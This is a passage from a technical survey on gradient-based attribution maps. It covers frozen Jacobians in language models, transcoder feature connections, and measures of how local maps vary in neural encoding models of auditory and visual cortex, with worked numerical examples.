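The proof starts from the earlier observation that a map's D entries cannot hold the D + 1 parameters of a formula w · x + b, so at least two different formulas for a region must have the same map. At some input in the region, these formulas give different outputs. The recovery formula uses the same map and input for both, so it returns the same number and must be wrong for at least one of them.

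The functions 2x + 1 and 2x + 5 both have a gradient of 2, but at x = 3 the first equals 7 and the second equals 11. The gradient and the input alone therefore don't determine the output.

The counting step requires the map to vary continuously with the parameters, an assumption missing from the proof. Without it, one could store two numbers in a single entry by interleaving their digits. The resulting map would satisfy the definitions, but nobody could read it as a measure of importance.

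The proposition also covers methods that explain the change in output from a baseline, even if the analyst has a map at the baseline too. In the two-unit network, moving from the baseline (0.5, 0) to the input (2, 0) raises the output by 4. Gradient times input is 1 at the baseline and 6 at the input, a difference of 5, and the missing −1 can't be recovered from the two gradients. This problem doesn't arise if the network has no offsets, or if the input and the baseline lie in the same region.

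Integrated gradients is complete, so its attributions cannot always be constant within a region. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a baseline of (0, 0) and a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Input | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Larger contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) | x₂ |
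| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) | Equal |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) | x₁ |

All three inputs lie in the region where x₁ has three times the weight of x₂. The contributions differ because the path from the baseline to each input first crosses the region where x₂ has the larger weight. This region covers two thirds of the path to (1.5, 1.5) but a quarter of the path to (4, 4).

This function jumps at some of its boundaries, which a ReLU network cannot do, but the reversal also occurs without jumps. The continuous function x₁ + 3x₂ + 4 ReLU(x₁ − 1) has gradient (5, 3) at all three inputs, while integrated gradients gives (3.5, 4.5), (6, 6) and (16, 12).

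Srinivas and Fleuret call the attributions at (1.5, 1.5) and (2, 2) counter-intuitive, since the output is more sensitive to x₁ at both points. The attributions are correct as contributions and wrong only as sensitivities, and the proposition explains why a method cannot supply both in one map. The proposition also makes a complete map a poor candidate for a global map, because contributions can change from one input to the next even within a region where the network is exactly affine and every input has the same gradient.

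### An exact matrix for one prompt

Language models contain normalisation, smooth gates and attention, so their gradients do not reproduce their outputs. Golden (2025) showed in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* that frozen maps do reproduce them. The input is a list of embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a prompt. The output is the vector from which the model predicts the next token.

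Golden freezes three things at their values for the prompt:

- in normalisation, the variance in the divisor, while the vector in the numerator stays free;
- in activation functions, the gate, such as the sigmoid in Swish;
- in attention, the softmax weights, while the values stay free.

The software does this by detaching these quantities, so automatic differentiation treats them as constants. This changes the derivative but not the model's output. The new derivative, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian, has one matrix per token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding up the products gives the output vector. No offsets remain, because the linear layers in these models have none.

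In double precision, the method reconstructed the output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, close to the limit set by rounding. Golden tested models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 14 billion parameters, and also demonstrated the method on four others, including Phi 4 and OLMo 2. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the product of the ordinary Jacobian and the embeddings was far from the largest model's output.

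The reconstruction holds only for the prompt that supplied the frozen values. Golden calls the models "pointwise" linear, in contrast to piecewise linear rectifier networks, where one map holds across a whole region. The detached Jacobian can be extremely different a short distance away in embedding space, and the old matrices may not reproduce the output at a nearby input even if the true output has barely changed. Golden argues that this matters less for language models, since real prompts use only a discrete set of embeddings. But swapping one word for another also changes the gates and attention weights, so the analyst has to compute the matrices again, and exact matrices for many prompts still don't provide one global map.

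Golden also found that the matrices are close to rank one. Across 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in a Qwen model and 1.06 in a Llama model. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so a value near 1 means that one input pattern and one output direction account for almost the whole matrix. For the bridge prompt, the leading output directions in the Llama model correspond to plausible next words such as "most" and "first". However, the matrices can still differ between prompts. If every prompt had a rank-one matrix with its own direction, the average of many such matrices could have a high rank.

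A steering experiment gives one example of what can happen when a matrix is applied to a prompt other than the one it was computed for. Golden computed the detached Jacobian of a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of a different phrase, and blended the result into the model's processing of that second phrase. Given "Here is a painting of the", a Qwen model continued with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Given a sentence about visiting New York, a Gemma model produced a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

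Golden takes these pilot results as evidence that the matrices capture meaning. The results also show why one prompt's matrix describes the model as a whole poorly. The frozen gates and attention weights contain information about the original phrase, and that information affects the result whatever input the matrix multiplies.

### What a heatmap gains from leaving out the changing term

Wróbel and colleagues leave out the changing term because it can amplify tiny fluctuations in L. Consider

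f(x) = (1 + 0.01 sin(1000x)) × x.

The factor in brackets stays between 0.99 and 1.01, so the frozen slope is always close to 1. But the derivative of that factor varies between −10 and 10, so near x = 1 the gradient varies between about −9 and 11. Someone who wants to know how the function produced its output would probably prefer the frozen slope.

DAVE computes the frozen map for 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of an image, rotates the maps back, averages them and multiplies the average by the image. The table compares DAVE with gradient times input and with the best of the five other methods that Wróbel and colleagues tested on each model. "Peak" is the percentage of cases in which the most important location fell on the right object, and "share" is the percentage of importance inside a box around the object.

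| Model | Peak: gradient × input | Peak: best other | Peak: DAVE | Share: gradient × input | Share: best other | Share: DAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 32.7 | 58.4 | 60.2 | 55.3 | 80.8 | 78.6 |
| DeiT-B | 30.3 | 55.5 | 63.5 | 62.7 | 79.6 | 82.2 |
| DeiT III-B | 30.0 | 53.8 | 65.8 | 67.3 | 81.9 | 82.4 |
| DINO-B | 33.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 70.0 | 82.3 | 83.4 |

DAVE has the best score in seven of the eight comparisons, though several margins are small. The table can't show how much of the gain comes from dropping the changing term and how much from averaging.

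A second set of results, on B-cos networks, comes closer to separating the effect of the frozen map from the effect of averaging. These networks are image classifiers designed so that the frozen map, multiplied by the input, serves as the explanation. On a B-cos vision transformer, the peak score was 55.7 for gradient times input, 79.7 for the network's own explanation, and 84.0 for DAVE, so most of the improvement came before any averaging. But training pushes the frozen weights of a B-cos network to line up with the input, so an ordinary network might gain less.

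DAVE uses averaging to remove grid-like patterns in the frozen maps that come from the network's patches and attention. According to Wróbel and colleagues, these patterns are stable across inputs, which makes them of little use for explaining one prediction. Someone looking for a global map wants the part that hardly changes from image to image, which is the part DAVE tries to filter out. In these networks, that part seems to reflect the architecture more than anything the network has learned about objects.

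Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, made a more direct comparison. They took four procedures that use gradients, including plain gradient maps and averages over noisy copies of the input, and replaced the gradient in each with a frozen map, which they call a pullback. They tested both versions on three image classifiers using five measures, which gave 60 comparisons. The pullback scored better in 46 and worse in seven, and the other seven were inconclusive.

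Two of the three classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG, are rectifier networks, whose frozen maps equal their gradients. To get a different map, Satkiewicz and colleagues softened the gates when working backwards through the network. A ReLU that receives −0.1 is off and normally contributes nothing to the map, but with their settings it keeps a weight of about 0.43. The 33 improvements in 40 comparisons on these networks are therefore evidence for softening, but they don't test the effect of the changing term. A softened map is also no longer exact, because it includes units that contributed nothing to the output.

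The third classifier, the Pyramid Vision Transformer, is the cleaner test because its gates are already smooth and Satkiewicz and colleagues did not soften them further. There the frozen maps were better in 13 of 20 comparisons, worse in five and inconclusive in two. These are the scores for the plain maps, without averaging or repeated steps:

| Measure | Gradient | Frozen map | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
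| Infidelity | 8.91 | 6.26 | Lower |
| Focus (importance on the right part of a mosaic of images) | 0.557 | 0.617 | Higher |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.105 | 0.119 | Higher |
| Monotonicity correlation | 0.185 | 0.164 | Higher |
| Maximum sensitivity (change in the map after a small change in the image) | 1.03 | 1.07 | Lower |

The last row doesn't fit the argument that the changing term makes maps unstable, because dropping the term made this transformer's map slightly less stable. With averaging over noisy copies, the frozen maps became more stable than the others, at 0.52 against 0.57, but most of that stability came from the averaging.

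The most consistent gains came from a procedure that moves the image along the map in several steps, recomputing the map after each one. Its pullback version did better than its gradient version in 14 of 15 comparisons and had the lowest infidelity of all the methods tested on each classifier. Using pullbacks instead of gradients reduced infidelity by a factor of 5.5 on ResNet50, 3.3 on VGG and 2.8 on the transformer. It also produced visible features of the target class, such as ostrich necks and beaks in photographs without ostriches. But the pullback version often did worse than the gradient version on a check of whether maps for different classes differ. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that classes share visual features, so some similarity between their maps would be legitimate.

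### Does a frozen map still measure sensitivity?

The frozen map describes what the network did to one input, and by construction it doesn't measure how the output responds when that input changes. Wróbel and colleagues state that their matrix is "not a local sensitivity descriptor". In the attention example at (2, 0), raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers the output by about 0.009. The gradient predicts this almost exactly, but the frozen map predicts a rise of 0.012, so an analyst who used it to decide which way to change x₂ would choose the wrong direction.

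The infidelity scores complicate the objection a little. Infidelity tests how the model responds to altered images by comparing the actual change in output with the change a map predicts, and the frozen maps did better on it. No map can predict the change better than the gradient for a small enough step, but the test uses larger alterations, and a gradient that changes rapidly can predict their effects poorly. A frozen map may therefore predict some large changes better than the gradient does, but this has to be tested because the map's definition doesn't guarantee it.

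Localisation scores do not help settle this, because a map can closely match an object's location without describing how the classifier responds to the object. In the suppressor experiments, edge detectors scored well without using the model.

Researchers also disagree about offsets. Satkiewicz and colleagues leave them out of their maps, arguing that an offset shifts which gates open but has no direction of its own in input space. This is reasonable if the map is meant to show directions, but it is a serious omission if the map is meant to account for the output, because offsets can supply much of it.

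### Splitting an attribution into a fixed weight and an activation

Each of the frozen maps above is specific to one input. Language model researchers have found a way to separate out a part that is the same for every input, but it requires replacing some of the model's components with approximations.

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token. Attention blocks and MLP blocks (small neural networks applied to one token at a time) read this vector and add their outputs to it. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) wanted to know which early pattern detectors in a model activate which later ones. Measurements on a single input could show that an early detector for Polish surnames activates a later detector, but not whether English surnames also activate that later detector or whether Polish surnames always do.

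Multiplying the early detector's activation by the later detector's gradient doesn't answer the question either. The path between the detectors runs through an MLP block, whose derivative changes with the input, so both factors are specific to one input.

Dunefsky and colleagues therefore replaced each MLP block with a transcoder. This is a wider ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained to give nearly the same output as the block while keeping most of its hidden units at zero. Each hidden unit, or feature, has an encoder vector e, which determines how strongly the feature activates, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the running vector in proportion to its activation. The direct contribution of feature i in one layer to feature j in a later layer is

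zᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · eⱼ),

where zᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i.

The product dᵢ · eⱼ is the global part because it depends only on the trained weights, so an analyst can compute it without running the model. If dᵢ = (2, 1) and eⱼ = (3, −1), the connection weight is 5 for every input. Feature i then contributes 2 to feature j on a text where its activation is 0.4, and nothing on a text where it is off. The weight can be separated from the activation because everything between the two features' activations is affine. Feature i adds a multiple of a fixed vector, and feature j takes a fixed weighted sum of the result before applying its own ReLU.

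The same idea gives a global map from the vocabulary to a feature. Multiplying the feature's encoder vector by a token's embedding gives that token's direct effect on the feature in any text. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Polish and other European surnames.

The connection weights describe the transcoders, so they describe the original model only as well as the transcoders imitate it. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as faithful as sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a model's activations instead of imitating a block. In a blind comparison on one model, the researchers could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features.

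The formula also covers only the direct path. A feature can influence another token through an attention head. That contribution is the attention weight times the product of a fixed vector and the running vector at the earlier token. The fixed vector is the same for every text, but the attention weight and the running vector depend on the text.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, describe a refinement that includes the paths through the layers in between. It places a Jacobian between the decoder and encoder vectors, with attention, normalisation and activation functions frozen at their values for the text:

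zᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · J(x) eⱼ).

This makes the attributions more reliable for a given text, but the factor in brackets now also depends on the text. The refined formula therefore has no global part, except where J(x) stays the same from one text to another.

In Golimblevskaia and colleagues' experiments, many strong connection weights matched the connections that appeared on relevant texts, but some did not hold across contexts. They therefore keep only the connections that stand out sharply from the rest, collect the candidate tokens these suggest for a feature, and run the model to check that each token activates it. Other researchers tried to correct the weights by averaging attributions over a dataset. The averages often differed substantially from the raw weights, which makes the averages sensitive to the choice of texts.

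## How much do the maps vary in practice, and how is that measured?

Looking at a few local maps may show that they differ from input to input, but comparing how much they vary in two models or two brain areas requires a number. Maps can differ in length, sign or direction, and the measures in use respond differently to each.

### Three measures on a set of maps

Take N local maps g₁, …, g_N, and let ḡ be the mean gradient, their average.

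- The cosine of two maps is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.
- The mean share is the squared length of the mean gradient divided by the average squared length of the maps, ‖ḡ‖² / (1/N Σ‖gᵢ‖²). It is 1 only if all the maps are equal.
- The leading share comes from stacking the maps as rows of a matrix, without subtracting their mean. It is the largest squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values, and it is 1 only if all the maps are multiples of one vector.

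The average squared distance of the maps from ḡ equals their average squared length minus ‖ḡ‖², so one minus the mean share is the fraction of the average squared length that comes from spread around the mean. The largest squared singular value is the most squared length the maps can have along any single direction, so the leading share measures how well one direction fits them all.

The earlier network with two rectifiers has the maps (3, −1), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (2, −2) in its four regions. If we take one input from each region, the squared lengths of the gradients are 10, 2, 0 and 8, with an average of 5. The mean gradient is (1.5, −0.5), with a squared length of 2.5, so the mean share is 2.5/5 = 0.5.

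To find the leading share, we multiply the transpose of the stacked matrix by the matrix itself, which gives a matrix with rows (14, −6) and (−6, 6). Its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the stacked matrix, 10 ± √52, or about 17.2 and 2.8. The leading share is therefore 17.2/20, or about 86%.

The two numbers differ because the leading share compares each map with its own multiple of a common direction, whereas the mean share compares every map with the same vector. The best single direction here is about (0.88, −0.47), and the four maps have components of 3.1, 0.4, 0 and 2.7 along it. Multiples of this direction fit the maps fairly well, but no single fixed map does, because the multiple needed ranges from 0 to 3.1 across the inputs.

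Two maps w and −w are an extreme case, with a leading share of 100% and a mean share of 0%. In the earlier logistic regression, the two maps had the same direction (cosine 1), but one was about 750 times longer, so their leading share is 100% and their mean share is only about 50%. The leading share is never smaller than the mean share, because the average of the squared components along ḡ is at least the square of their average.

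Cosines ignore length. The cosine is 0.89 between (3, −1) and (2, −2), 0.45 between (3, −1) and (1, 1), and 0 between (1, 1) and (2, −2). The fourth map, (0, 0), has no direction, so an analyst has to leave it out of this comparison, although it counts in the mean share.

The lowest possible value of both shares depends on the size of the problem. With two features, the leading share can't fall below 50%, so 86% is less impressive than it would be with a thousand features. The mean share is 0.25 for four perpendicular maps of equal length and 0.001 for a thousand such maps, so a small sample can make maps look more alike than they are.

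Ordinary principal component analysis subtracts the mean map first, so its components describe how the maps differ from their mean. For the four maps, the first component then points along (1, −1) and accounts for 80% of the variance. If a thousand maps were almost identical, an analyst might need dozens of components to describe the tiny differences between them, even though one map would approximate them all well.

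### Maps that follow speech

In *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses*, Keshishian, Akbari and colleagues (2020) applied a measure of this kind to networks that predict brain responses to speech. Five patients with electrodes implanted for epilepsy treatment listened to half an hour of stories. Of the electrodes that responded to speech, 50 were in Heschl's gyrus, which includes the primary auditory cortex, and 47 were in the superior temporal gyrus, which is mostly nonprimary. They used a separate convolutional network for each of the 97 electrodes.

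The input was the last 400 milliseconds of sound, given as the energy in 32 frequency bands at 40 time steps. The output was the strength of the electrode's fast activity (70–150 Hz), which correlates with the firing of nearby neurons. Neuroscientists often model such a response with one fixed weight per band and time step, a linear map called the spectrotemporal receptive field. The network's local map has the same 1,280 entries but changes with the sound, so Keshishian and colleagues call it the dynamic receptive field. The networks' hidden layers use rectifiers without offsets, so multiplying each map by its input and adding one final constant gives the exact prediction.

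They computed a map every 10 milliseconds for 40 seconds of speech held out from the networks' training, which gave about 4,000 maps per electrode. Their measure, complexity, is the sum of the singular values of the stacked maps divided by the largest one. It is 1 if all the maps are parallel. For the four maps above, the singular values are 4.15 and 1.67, so the complexity is 1.40 out of a possible 2.

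| Average over electrodes | Heschl's gyrus | Superior temporal gyrus |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in R² over the linear model | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Complexity | 41.0 | 59.7 |
| Complexity after aligning the maps in time | 38.8 | 46.8 |
| Longest time for which a pattern persists | 101 ms | 157 ms |
| Variation in the size of the map | 0.0046 | 0.0049 |

Across the electrodes, complexity had a correlation of 0.66 with the networks' gain over the linear model in predicting recorded activity. This is the best evidence that the variation in the maps is more than fitting noise, because complexity comes from the networks' gradients alone, and random variation would not be expected to improve predictions for new speech.

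Noise may still raise the scores. Because complexity adds up the singular values without squaring them, it gives weak directions more influence than the leading share does. An electrode with a complexity of 41 could have 41 equal singular values and the rest zero, which gives a leading share of about 2%. It could also have one large value and 1,279 equally small ones, which gives a leading share of 44%. Fitting errors tend to add many weak directions, as in the second case. Keshishian and colleagues reduced these errors by averaging the maps of 20 networks, each trained with a different twentieth of the data left out, and by setting to zero any entries whose sign was inconsistent across the networks. They also found that the differences between electrodes hardly depended on the networks' random starting weights or on which half of the test speech they used.

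Much of the complexity reflects timing. Suppose three maps are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), where the entries are weights on three successive moments. Each pair has a cosine of 0 and the complexity is 3, the maximum, even though the maps differ only by a shift in time. At many electrodes, the weights followed a sound as it receded into the past, which lets the network keep responding to a brief sound. Keshishian and colleagues call this temporal hold. When they shifted each electrode's maps to line up as well as possible, the gap in complexity between the two areas shrank from 18.7 to 8.0, so more than half of it was due to similar patterns at different delays.

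After alignment, a clustering algorithm found only one main group of maps at 85% of the electrodes, so a complexity of 40 or 60 doesn't mean that a network switches between that many distinct patterns. The average map closely resembled the linear model's receptive field, although the resemblance was weaker at more complex electrodes.

### A few directions per neuron

A handful of directions can be enough to describe how a single neuron's local maps vary. In *Convolutional neural network models describe the encoding subspace of local circuits*, Wingert, Parida and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons in the auditory cortex of four ferrets while the animals listened to thousands of short clips of natural sound. They fitted a convolutional network to the neurons at each recording site and computed each neuron's local map every 10 milliseconds. Each map had 800 entries, one for every combination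 of 32 frequency bands and 25 delays.

In a principal component analysis of each neuron's maps, 2 to 11 components accounted for 90% of the variance for most neurons in primary auditory cortex, with a mean of 7. Three components accounted for 81% on average.

As with ridge functions, if all of a model's maps lie exactly in the space spanned by seven vectors, the output depends only on seven weighted sums of the features. A space that holds 90% of the variance in the maps meets this condition only approximately, and the missing 10% could affect the predictions. Wingert and colleagues tested whether it does by projecting each sound onto the smaller space and training a new network on only the resulting values.

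| Model | Median correlation with the recorded response |
|---|---|
| One weighted sum followed by a fixed curve | 0.435 |
| New network on the components alone | 0.633 |
| Full convolutional network | 0.650 |

The first model in the table is a ridge function, so its maps are all parallel. The new network kept 92% of the full network's advantage over this model. Using enough components to account for 99% of the variance made the predictions slightly worse, so the loss of the other 8% probably isn't due to directions that the analysis discarded.

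The maps lay within a few directions, but their variation still mattered for prediction. When Wingert and colleagues allowed only a weighted sum of the components, which gives a constant map, the predictions were about as good as the ridge function's. Adding squares and products of the components improved the predictions, but they were still worse than the new network's. One of their example neurons fired strongly when a component was either very positive or very negative. The slope along that component has opposite signs on the two sides, so averaging the maps could cancel a direction to which the neuron is very sensitive.

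The seven components for these neurons and the complexity of 41 or more for the speech electrodes are compatible, because one set of maps can give numbers close to both. Suppose the maps have 800 singular values, of which seven are equal and large, and the other 793 are equal and small and make up 10% of the sum of squares. Ignoring centring, seven components account for 90% of that sum, but the complexity is about 32. The two studies also differ in species, sounds and type of recording, so we cannot tell from their figures which brain is more nonlinear.

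The journal version of the ferret study is Wingert, Parida and colleagues (2026), *Convolutional neural network models describe the encoding subspace of local circuits*. Its data record lists the paper as in press at *Nature Neuroscience* and contains 2,874 neurons, compared with 1,751 in the preprint's model comparisons. The same laboratory has also modelled more than 3,000 ferret neurons together. Parida, Wingert and colleagues (2026), in *A low-dimensional, generalizable encoding manifold for auditory cortex*, found that a few dimensions capture that model's internal activity, which is a different quantity from its gradients.

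### An index built on distances from the mean map

Brain imaging studies need a measure that gives one value per location in the brain. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model*, propose an index called JNE, for Jacobian-based nonlinearity evaluation. For each input i, the analyst adds up the absolute differences between the local map and the mean gradient over all the features j:

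dᵢ = Σⱼ |gᵢⱼ − ḡⱼ|.

The index is the standard deviation of these distances, where d̄ is their average:

JNE = √(1/N Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)²).

In a linear model, every map equals the mean gradient, so all the distances are zero and so is the index. Gao and colleagues also state that the index rises steadily as nonlinearity becomes stronger, and they ran several simulations to check this.

One simulation computed the index for single activation functions. For each point between −10 and 10, it used the slopes at 1,001 inputs from a tiny window around that point. For smooth functions such as Swish, the curve of index values closely followed the size of the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes. For a ReLU, the curve was flat except for a peak at zero.

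Another simulation used untrained networks with 768 inputs and random weights. The index was 0 without activation functions, about 0.12 with an early ReLU, 0.14 with a late one and 0.16 with both. Other activation functions gave nearly the same values. A third simulation multiplied random maps by a factor that rose and fell. The correlation between the index and this factor was 0.87 for 10 maps and at least 0.99 for 100 or more.

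Gao and colleagues then applied the index to data from four participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset, a collection of brain scans from people looking at photographs. The scans measure blood oxygenation, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small cubes of tissue called voxels. They described each photograph with 768 numbers from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and fitted a ReLU network to predict the voxel responses from those numbers. They computed the index from the maps for 1,000 test images.

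The maps varied least in the primary visual cortex, more in intermediate areas and most in areas that respond to complex content such as faces, bodies and places. But in one participant the intermediate areas were not clearly above the primary cortex, and in another a face area had a lower average than the early areas. A linear model without the ReLUs predicted the responses about as well as the nonlinear one. Gao and colleagues attribute this to CLIP, whose features already contain much of the nonlinear processing, and conclude that comparing the accuracy of two models is a poor way to detect nonlinearity.

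That conclusion is too strong for the step they measured, from CLIP features to brain responses. If a linear model predicts that step equally well, the variation in the nonlinear model's maps may be small compared with the mean gradient, or may add little to the predictions. The index can't be used to tell these cases apart because it doesn't measure the variation relative to the size of the maps. In the speech study, by contrast, electrodes with more varied maps also gained more from the nonlinear model.

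### How the index can be zero when the maps differ

A standard deviation of distances measures how unequal the distances are, so it is zero if all the maps are equally far from their mean. For example, if f = |w · x| and the data are symmetric around zero, half of the inputs have the map w and half have −w, so the mean gradient is zero. Every map is at the same distance from this mean, so JNE is 0, the same as for a linear model, even though the best linear prediction of f on these data has zero slope.

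The four maps of the two-rectifier network also have an index of exactly zero. Their mean is (1.5, −0.5), and they differ from it by (1.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 1.5), (−1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −1.5). The absolute values in each difference add up to 2.

If a share p of the inputs has one map, the rest have another, and the two maps are a distance D apart, then the average distance from the mean map is 2p(1 − p)D. The index is √(p(1 − p)) × |1 − 2p| × D.

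| Share of inputs with the rarer map | Average distance from the mean | JNE |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 D | 0.10 D |
| 5% | 0.10 D | 0.20 D |
| 15% | 0.26 D | 0.25 D |
| 30% | 0.42 D | 0.18 D |
| 50% | 0.50 D | 0 |

The index peaks when about 15% of the inputs have the rarer map. It then falls as that share grows, even though the maps become more mixed, so it does not rise steadily with nonlinearity.

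The simulations could not reveal this problem. In a tiny window around a point on a smooth curve, the slope changes at a nearly constant rate, so the standard deviation and the average of the distances are both proportional to the second derivative. Multiplying random maps by a factor also changes both measures in proportion. The ReLU is the exception, because about half the slopes in a window centred on zero are 0 and the rest are 1. If the 1,001 inputs are evenly spaced, the index at the peak is only about 0.0005, while the average distance is 0.5. Gao and colleagues rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1 before plotting it, which makes even a tiny peak look large.

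The index was above zero in the random networks because many units switch on and off there, and the distances are rarely all equal. With many features, though, the distances may be nearly equal. If a map's differences from the mean were 768 independent normal values of equal spread, the standard deviation of the distances would be less than 3% of their average. The entries of a fitted model's maps are not independent, so the percentage could be higher, but the index would still leave out the average distance, which is the main part of the variation.

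The average distance is the simplest replacement. It is zero only if all the maps are equal, and Gao and colleagues already compute it as a step towards the index. For a measure that doesn't depend on the strength of the response, an analyst can divide the average squared straight-line distance by the average squared length of the maps, which gives one minus the mean share.

Scores for single images need the same correction. Gao and colleagues score an image by (dᵢ − d̄)², where dᵢ is the distance between the image's map and the mean map, and d̄ is the average of those distances. They interpret a high score as a strongly nonlinear response. Suppose a one-feature model has slopes of 5, 5, −5, −5 and 0 at five images. The mean slope is 0, so the distances are 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0, and their average is 4. The scores are therefore 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16. The fifth image gets the highest score even though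 it is the only one whose map equals the mean map.

It is not known whether the visual areas would keep the same order under a different measure. Gao and colleagues compared four versions of the index, with different distances and scalings, and the resulting brain maps correlated at 0.92 or higher. But all four versions end by taking a standard deviation of distances, so their agreement doesn't show whether the order depends on that step. A high index in a face area could mean that most images have similar maps and a few have very different ones. The scores for groups of similar images fit this explanation. In one face area they ranged from 0.015 to 0.095, with two groups far above most others, while in the primary visual cortex they ranged only from 0.010 to 0.021.

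The group had reported the same ordering earlier with another method. In *LinBridge*, Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained a network to split the local maps into one shared map and a deviation for each image. Across voxels, the shared map's accuracy correlated at 0.997 with that of the full nonlinear model. Both therefore do well and badly in the same places, but this doesn't show that they are equally accurate, because a map with half the accuracy everywhere would also correlate perfectly. The paper also reports that the shared map matched or outperformed the full model in some regions, where the variation between maps evidently contributed little to accuracy.

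For each voxel, LinBridge reduces the deviations to one number per image, arranges the images in order of similarity and fits a straight line through the numbers. The nonlinearity score is the steepness of that line. Deviations of 2, −2, −2 and 2 give a slope of zero, so a voxel with large swings but no overall trend would count as linear. JNE has a different flaw, so the agreement between the two methods somewhat supports the ordering. But both rely on the same scans and on features from CLIP.

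### What the numbers depend on

Any such measure depends on which inputs are chosen. In the four-map example, each region supplied one input. If 70% of the inputs had the map (3, −1) and each of the other three maps applied to 10%, the mean share would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 and the leading share from 86% to 96%, even though the network had not changed. For the speech networks, the 4,000 maps per electrode came from eight sentences, and successive inputs shared 39 of their 40 time steps. The maps therefore provide much less independent evidence than maps from 4,000 unrelated inputs would. The ferret study deliberately used a wide range of sounds, which may have revealed variation that speech alone would not.

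The units of the features also matter, because they rescale the weights. The table shows how the measures change for the four maps if an analyst records one feature in units ten times as large.

| Units | Cosine of the second and fourth maps | Mean share | Leading share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.50 | 86% |
| First feature in larger units | 0.98 | 0.64 | over 99% |
| Second feature in larger units | −0.98 | 0.18 | 99% |

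Maps that are all equal or all parallel stay so in any units. Otherwise, the choice of scale partly determines the result. In the documentation of deepSTRF, a software library for modelling responses to sound, *Ferret AC encoding subspace (Wingert 2026)* describes the ferret study's preprocessing, which takes the logarithm of the sound energy and then scales each frequency band separately to run from 0 to 1. A band in which the energy hardly varies thus gets the same range as one in which it varies a lot, and a different scaling could give a different number of components.

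These studies all measured maps over processed features rather than raw inputs. The auditory models start from the energy in each frequency band, and the visual models start from CLIP features. If a voxel's response were an exact weighted sum of CLIP features, its map over those features would be the same for every photograph and JNE would be zero, but its map over the pixels would still vary because CLIP is nonlinear.

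The measures also describe a fitted model, which can be more or less linear than the brain. Two models with almost the same predictions can have very different gradients, as the earlier example with a rapid sine wave shows. Averaging the maps of several fitted networks, as both auditory studies did, reduces these differences but does not remove errors the networks share. A model can also be more linear than the brain if it was trained on too little data. Keshishian and colleagues estimated that doubling the training data would reduce their networks' prediction error by about 11%, so the networks had probably not learned all the structure in the responses.

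Brain scans add a further difficulty because blood flow responds nonlinearly to neural activity. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their index covers the whole path from image features to blood oxygenation, and that standard scans cannot fully separate the neurons' contribution from that of the blood vessels.

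## What survives when many gradients are combined into one or a few maps?

If a pipeline's local maps differ, an analyst can average them into one map, the mean gradient. For Gaussian inputs, the mean gradient is also the slope of the affine function that best fits the pipeline's output, so it has a clear meaning even if no single input has that map. But slopes of opposite sign cancel in an average, so a feature can look irrelevant even though the output depends on it strongly. Averaging squares or products of slopes avoids this cancellation, and sorting the maps into groups gives several signed maps instead of one.

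### The mean gradient is the slope of a linear fit

Suppose an analyst records the output at many inputs and fits an affine function by least squares, without taking any derivatives. With enough inputs, the slopes of the fit approach Σ⁻¹ Cov(x, f(x)), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and Cov(x, f(x)) lists each feature's covariance with the output. Stein's lemma, a result from statistics, relates these covariances to the gradient. If x is Gaussian,

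Cov(x, f(x)) = Σ E[∇f(x)],

where E is the average over the distribution of inputs. Multiplying both sides by Σ⁻¹ leaves the mean gradient on the right, so the mean gradient equals the slopes of the best affine fit.

For one feature with mean 0 and variance 1, the proof is short. The Gaussian density φ satisfies φ′(x) = −xφ(x), so integration by parts gives

E[x f(x)] = −∫ f(x) φ′(x) dx = ∫ f′(x) φ(x) dx = E[f′(x)].

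For f = x³, both sides are 3 and the best line is 3x.

The lemma requires that f has no jumps and does not grow too fast. The bend in a ReLU is allowed, but the lemma fails for a function that jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Its gradient is 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, while the best-fitting line has a slope of about 0.80.

Econometricians call the mean gradient the average derivative. Thomas Stoker (1986), in *Consistent Estimation of Scaled Coefficients*, used it for models where the expected outcome is an unknown function of one weighted sum, g(w · x). Every gradient of such a ridge function is a multiple of w, so the mean gradient is too, and it gives the relative weights unless the average slope of g is zero. The analyst does not even need derivatives. For any smooth density p that falls to zero at the edges of its range, integration by parts gives

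E[∇f(x)] = −E[f(x) ∇log p(x)].

For a standard Gaussian, −∇log p(x) is x, and the formula becomes Stein's lemma.

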